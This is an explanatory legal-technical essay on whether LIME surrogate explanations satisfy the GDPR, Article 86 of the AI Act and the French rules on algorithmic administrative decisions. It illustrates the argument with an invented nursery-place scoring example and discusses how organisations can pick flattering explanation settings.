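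Shapley values would not help. With the same reference values, they are 22.5, 18 and −13.5, which match the weights from the wide kernel and add up to 27. The town also reached 27, but by adding two numbers and halving the result.

LIME does well on clarity, because three features with signed weights are concise and far easier to read than the code of a real scoring system. The list also helps the family understand which data the computer used, but only if K is large enough to include everything important. The town could tell the family this without a surrogate, because it knows which inputs its program uses.

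A surrogate can suggest which changes in the data would have altered the result. The first surrogate predicts that the family would have scored 47.25 if it lived in the town. The true figure is 54, so the surrogate is right that the family would have got a place but wrong about the margin. LIME's counterfactuals were often much less accurate than this in White and d'Avila Garcez's tests. The town can avoid such errors by running its own program on the changed application, and any company that runs its own model can do the same. The court's suggestion about changes in the data is therefore a weak reason to use LIME.

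The surrogate fails to explain the procedure itself. A parent might read the +18 and spread it over the 11 months the family has waited. At about 1.6 points a month, another eight months would seem to raise the score from 27 to just over 40, so the family would decide to wait. But its score would not change, because it has already passed the eight-month limit. A family that wants to argue in court that halving outsiders' points is unlawful also needs to know that the town halves them, which it could not learn from a weight of −13.5 or −27.

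One could object that this example is unfair because the town's rule is so short. A bank with a large neural network has no comparable rule, and the CJEU has said that a step-by-step description would not satisfy the law anyway. A summary of how the network behaves near the applicant may then be the only intelligible account of its "principles". This is the best argument for LIME under the judgment, and it is partly convincing. A bank could reasonably use LIME to find out which of a hundred inputs to mention.

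The court asks what the company actually applied, and the bank can state much of that without approximation. It knows what data it collected and where it got them, what the network was trained to predict, what score an applicant needs and how people used the score. It can also run the network on changed data and report the exact results. If the bank adds a LIME list, it should say that the list is an approximation. If it sends only the list, it gives an estimate and leaves out facts it knows.

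CK's case shows the danger of an explanation that is simpler than the procedure. "Equal weighting" is as easy to read as a linear surrogate with equal weights, but it accompanied a favourable score that did not match the outcome. The CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference if the Vienna court found one. A surrogate can create a similar difference, as when the wide-kernel surrogate estimates the refused family's score at 33.75 instead of 27. A town that relied on this surrogate would have to explain the 6.75-point difference to the family.

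### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. A company can fall outside it by having a person make the final decision, provided that person does not simply follow the score. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers some of these cases. *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives a right to an explanation of decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of certain systems, whether or not a human was involved.

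Those systems are the high-risk ones listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. Article 86 excludes point 2 of the annex, on critical infrastructure. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the *deployer*, the organisation using the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

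The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The European consumer organisation BEUC concludes in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. A loan applicant rejected by a computer alone would therefore use the GDPR, while one rejected by a loan officer who consulted a score might need Article 86.

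A LIME list could help with the second half of the explanation, since "main elements" sounds like a short list of important factors, but it can't help with the first half, the system's role. To explain that role, the deployer has to say whether the loan officer saw the score, how much weight she gave it and whether she could overrule it. A surrogate approximates the score and contains no information about the officer. If she refused the loan because of something she learned in an interview, even a perfectly faithful surrogate would leave out the main element of the decision.

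BEUC wants Article 86 to require much more than this. Deployers would have to disclose the purpose of the system, the specific data they used, and how they used it to reach the outcome. BEUC also wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. It argues that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also applies to the AI Act, because both laws refer to a right to explanation and use the word "meaningful", and because the CJEU based its reasoning on fundamental rights that apply to both.

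BEUC's argument from purpose is good, but the wording of the two laws differs more than it suggests. The GDPR refers to "the logic involved", and the judges derived the duty to explain the procedure from that phrase, read in light of its purpose. Article 86 of the AI Act refers to the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A court could hold that this requires less detail about the calculation and more about the people involved in the decision. BEUC itself is asking for official guidelines on the point, and for new legislation if those prove insufficient.

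Article 86's start date is also less clear than it should be. The AI omnibus, an EU law amending the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new date for systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027, and that the postponement concerns sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III.

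Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and makes no exception for that chapter. Before the omnibus, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave the same date. Read literally, the amended timetable means that the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026.

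A deployer could argue that no system in Annex III is legally "high-risk" yet, because the rule that classifies them, Article 6(2), belongs to the postponed part of Chapter III. Article 86 would then be in force but would apply to no system until December 2027. The person asking for an explanation could reply that Article 86 refers directly to systems listed in Annex III, and that legislators could have listed the right among the exceptions if they had wanted to postpone it. Both readings are plausible, and an organisation that waits until the end of 2027 to prepare its explanations is relying on the first.

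### The French rules for public authorities

Of these laws, France's comes closest to requiring a *complete explanation*, which is an account of every input used and how each entered the calculation that produced the decision. Molnar had this kind of legal duty in mind when he wrote, in the earlier edition of his book, that LIME would not be sufficient.

In 2018 a group of senators challenged a law that adapted French data protection rules to the GDPR. The law let public authorities make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The senators argued that officials would give up their duty to judge each case. They were especially worried about algorithms that learn and revise their own rules, because an authority might not know which rules it had applied.

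The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld this part of the law in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), but only after setting out the safeguards that made it acceptable. The authority must define the rules and criteria in advance. It must say in the decision that it used an algorithm and, on request, disclose the algorithm's main characteristics. The person can appeal within the administration, and whoever hears the appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone. A judge can also demand the algorithm's characteristics. An authority may not decide by algorithm alone if the algorithm processes sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin.

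The decision sets a stricter rule on secrecy than the CJEU does. If an authority cannot explain how an algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not use that algorithm as the only basis for a decision. A private company in Dun & Bradstreet's position can keep using its model while a court decides how much to disclose, but a French authority in the same position has to involve a person or choose another algorithm.

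The passage most relevant to surrogates requires an authority to control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it processed her case. The Conseil constitutionnel concluded that an authority cannot rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

This does not ban machine learning as such, because a network that engineers train once and then freeze does not revise its rules while in use, and the authority could approve each new version. But the authority would still have to explain in detail what the network did with a person's data. An amendment at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, contained almost the same words about explaining in detail. Its supporters wrote that they wanted to stop authorities from automating decisions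 with algorithms that the authorities no longer control and cannot explain, and gave deep learning as an example. Their statement is not law, but it shows what at least some legislators expected the duty to rule out.

A separate rule, article R. 311-3-1-2 of the code on relations between the public and the administration, lists what the authority has to tell someone who asks. It dates from the *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), published in the Journal officiel de la République française. The table applies the article's four items to the nursery place. The example, including its data sources, is invented.

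| What the authority must disclose | A full answer to the family | What a local surrogate supplies |
|---|---|---|
| How far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision | The computer decided alone | Nothing |
| The data processed, and their sources | Employment, from the parents' payslips; waiting time, from the town's register; address, from a utility bill | The names of some or all of the features, but no sources |
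| The parameters and, where there is one, their weighting, as applied to the person | 30 points for work; 3 points a month for 8 months at most; half the total for an outside address; 40 points for a place | Weights of 22.5, 18 and −13.5, or of 15, 12 and −27 |
| The operations carried out | Add 30 and 24, halve the 54 and compare the resulting 27 with 40 | A sum that the town never calculated |

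The first item corresponds to the AI Act's "role of the AI system", and a surrogate gives no information about it, for the same reason. The second matters most to a family whose record contains a mistake. If the town took their address from an out-of-date utility bill, the parents need to know that, but altered copies of the record cannot show where the address came from.

The third item is the easiest to get wrong because a surrogate also produces values called weights. Those weights depend on the analyst's settings, whereas the weighting in the French rule is the one the authority applied. In the nursery example, changing the kernel doubles the surrogate's weight on the address but leaves the town's weighting unchanged.

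An analyst could recover the operations of a rule this short by querying the program often enough. If she varied the waiting time one month at a time, she would see the score stop rising after the eighth month, and she could discover the halving by comparing pairs of applications with different addresses. But she would be reconstructing the rule, not fitting a sparse linear model to it, and the authority she was working for would already have the rule.

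With a neural network, the authority could list every operation, but nobody could read the result. Even a small network with 20 inputs and two layers of 50 units has 3,651 parameters. Printing them all would literally satisfy the third and fourth items, but it would not be intelligible. A LIME list would be intelligible, but it would contain neither the parameters nor the operations. A scorecard with a dozen lines meets both demands. The French rules therefore push an authority that wants to automate a decision completely towards a model that people can read, as Rudin recommends for other reasons.

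The same distinction applies when a bank documents a credit model for its supervisors. A collection of LIME lists would record how the model responded in some cases, which could be useful evidence in a validation report. The bank would have to explain elsewhere in the documents how it built the model, what data it used and what limits the model has.

### When the explainer has something to hide

All these duties leave the explanation to the organisation that made the decision. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes methods like LIME and SHAP unsuitable for meeting legal duties of transparency. The paper distinguishes cooperative situations from adversarial ones, in which the person who gives the explanation and the person who receives it have opposing interests. A developer debugging her own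 model is in a cooperative situation and wants the most revealing explanation she can get. A bank that has refused a loan is in an adversarial one. It expects the customer to use the explanation against it, so it has an incentive to make its decision look incontestable.

Courts cope with conflicting interests in many legal disputes, but Bordt and colleagues argue that surrogates pose a special problem because they are ambiguous. One decision has many possible explanations, and a provider can pick the one that suits it without being detected. A provider with something to hide can exploit the choices that earlier sections treated as technical difficulties, such as the kernel width, the bins, the fill for missing patches and the random seed.

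The nursery example shows how easy this is. Suppose the town wants to avoid drawing attention to how it treats outsiders, and limits its explanations to two features. With the narrow kernel, the list would begin with the family's address, at −27. With the wide kernel, it would contain only the parents' jobs and the time on the waiting list. The town could choose the wide kernel without falsifying any number, and could point out that it takes more evidence into account.

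Bordt and colleagues argue that checking the explanation does not solve the problem. An outsider can at best test whether it is consistent with the decision, and many convenient explanations would pass. An examiner with full access to the model could test much more, but she would do better to study the model's decisions directly. For example, she could find out whether a bank discriminates by comparing how its model treats different groups, without needing the bank's explanations. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to give companies this much discretion has to forbid black-box models for the decision in question and require interpretable ones.

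The paper concluded that the draft AI Act contained no general duty to explain. Since then, Article 86 of the final Act and the CJEU's decision in CK's case have given more people a right to explanations from organisations with opposing interests, which makes the paper's argument more pressing.

The best reply to them starts from CK's case. Dun & Bradstreet had every reason to say as little as possible, and what it did say was apparently misleading, but its explanation still helped her. It implied that she had good credit, which contradicted the phone operator's refusal and gave the Vienna court grounds to ask what had really happened. Someone who receives no explanation has nothing to compare with the decision. The family with the two-item list could make a similar complaint, because the town would have explained a refusal by naming two things that counted in the family's favour.

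This also partly answers the claim that explanations are redundant once an examiner can test the model. Examiners cannot investigate every refusal, and people need some reason to ask for an investigation. The CJEU treated the explanation as something that lets a person decide whether and how to contest a decision. Authorities and courts can also obtain information that a company regards as secret, so if a company invents a convenient explanation, they may compare it with the real procedure.

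Regulators could also remove some of the choices that worry Bordt and colleagues by requiring every lender to use the same reference values, kernel width and number of features. A lender could then no longer pick the most flattering list for each applicant. But it could still choose a model for which the required settings happened to give harmless explanations, and the settings themselves could be bad. If a regulator had prescribed the wide kernel and two features, the refused family would still have received a list that left out its address.

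These replies defend explanations better than they defend surrogates. A contradiction like the one in CK's case exposes only a careless provider. If the town had allowed three features instead of two, its list would have had no obvious contradiction and still would not have mentioned the halving. An exact claim is much easier to check. If the town states that it halves the points of families outside its boundary, or that this family would have scored 54 with an address inside it, an inspector can run the program to see whether that is true. If the town states that the address has a weight of −13.5, the inspector first has to ask how the analyst made and weighted the copies, and the town can defend several different answers.
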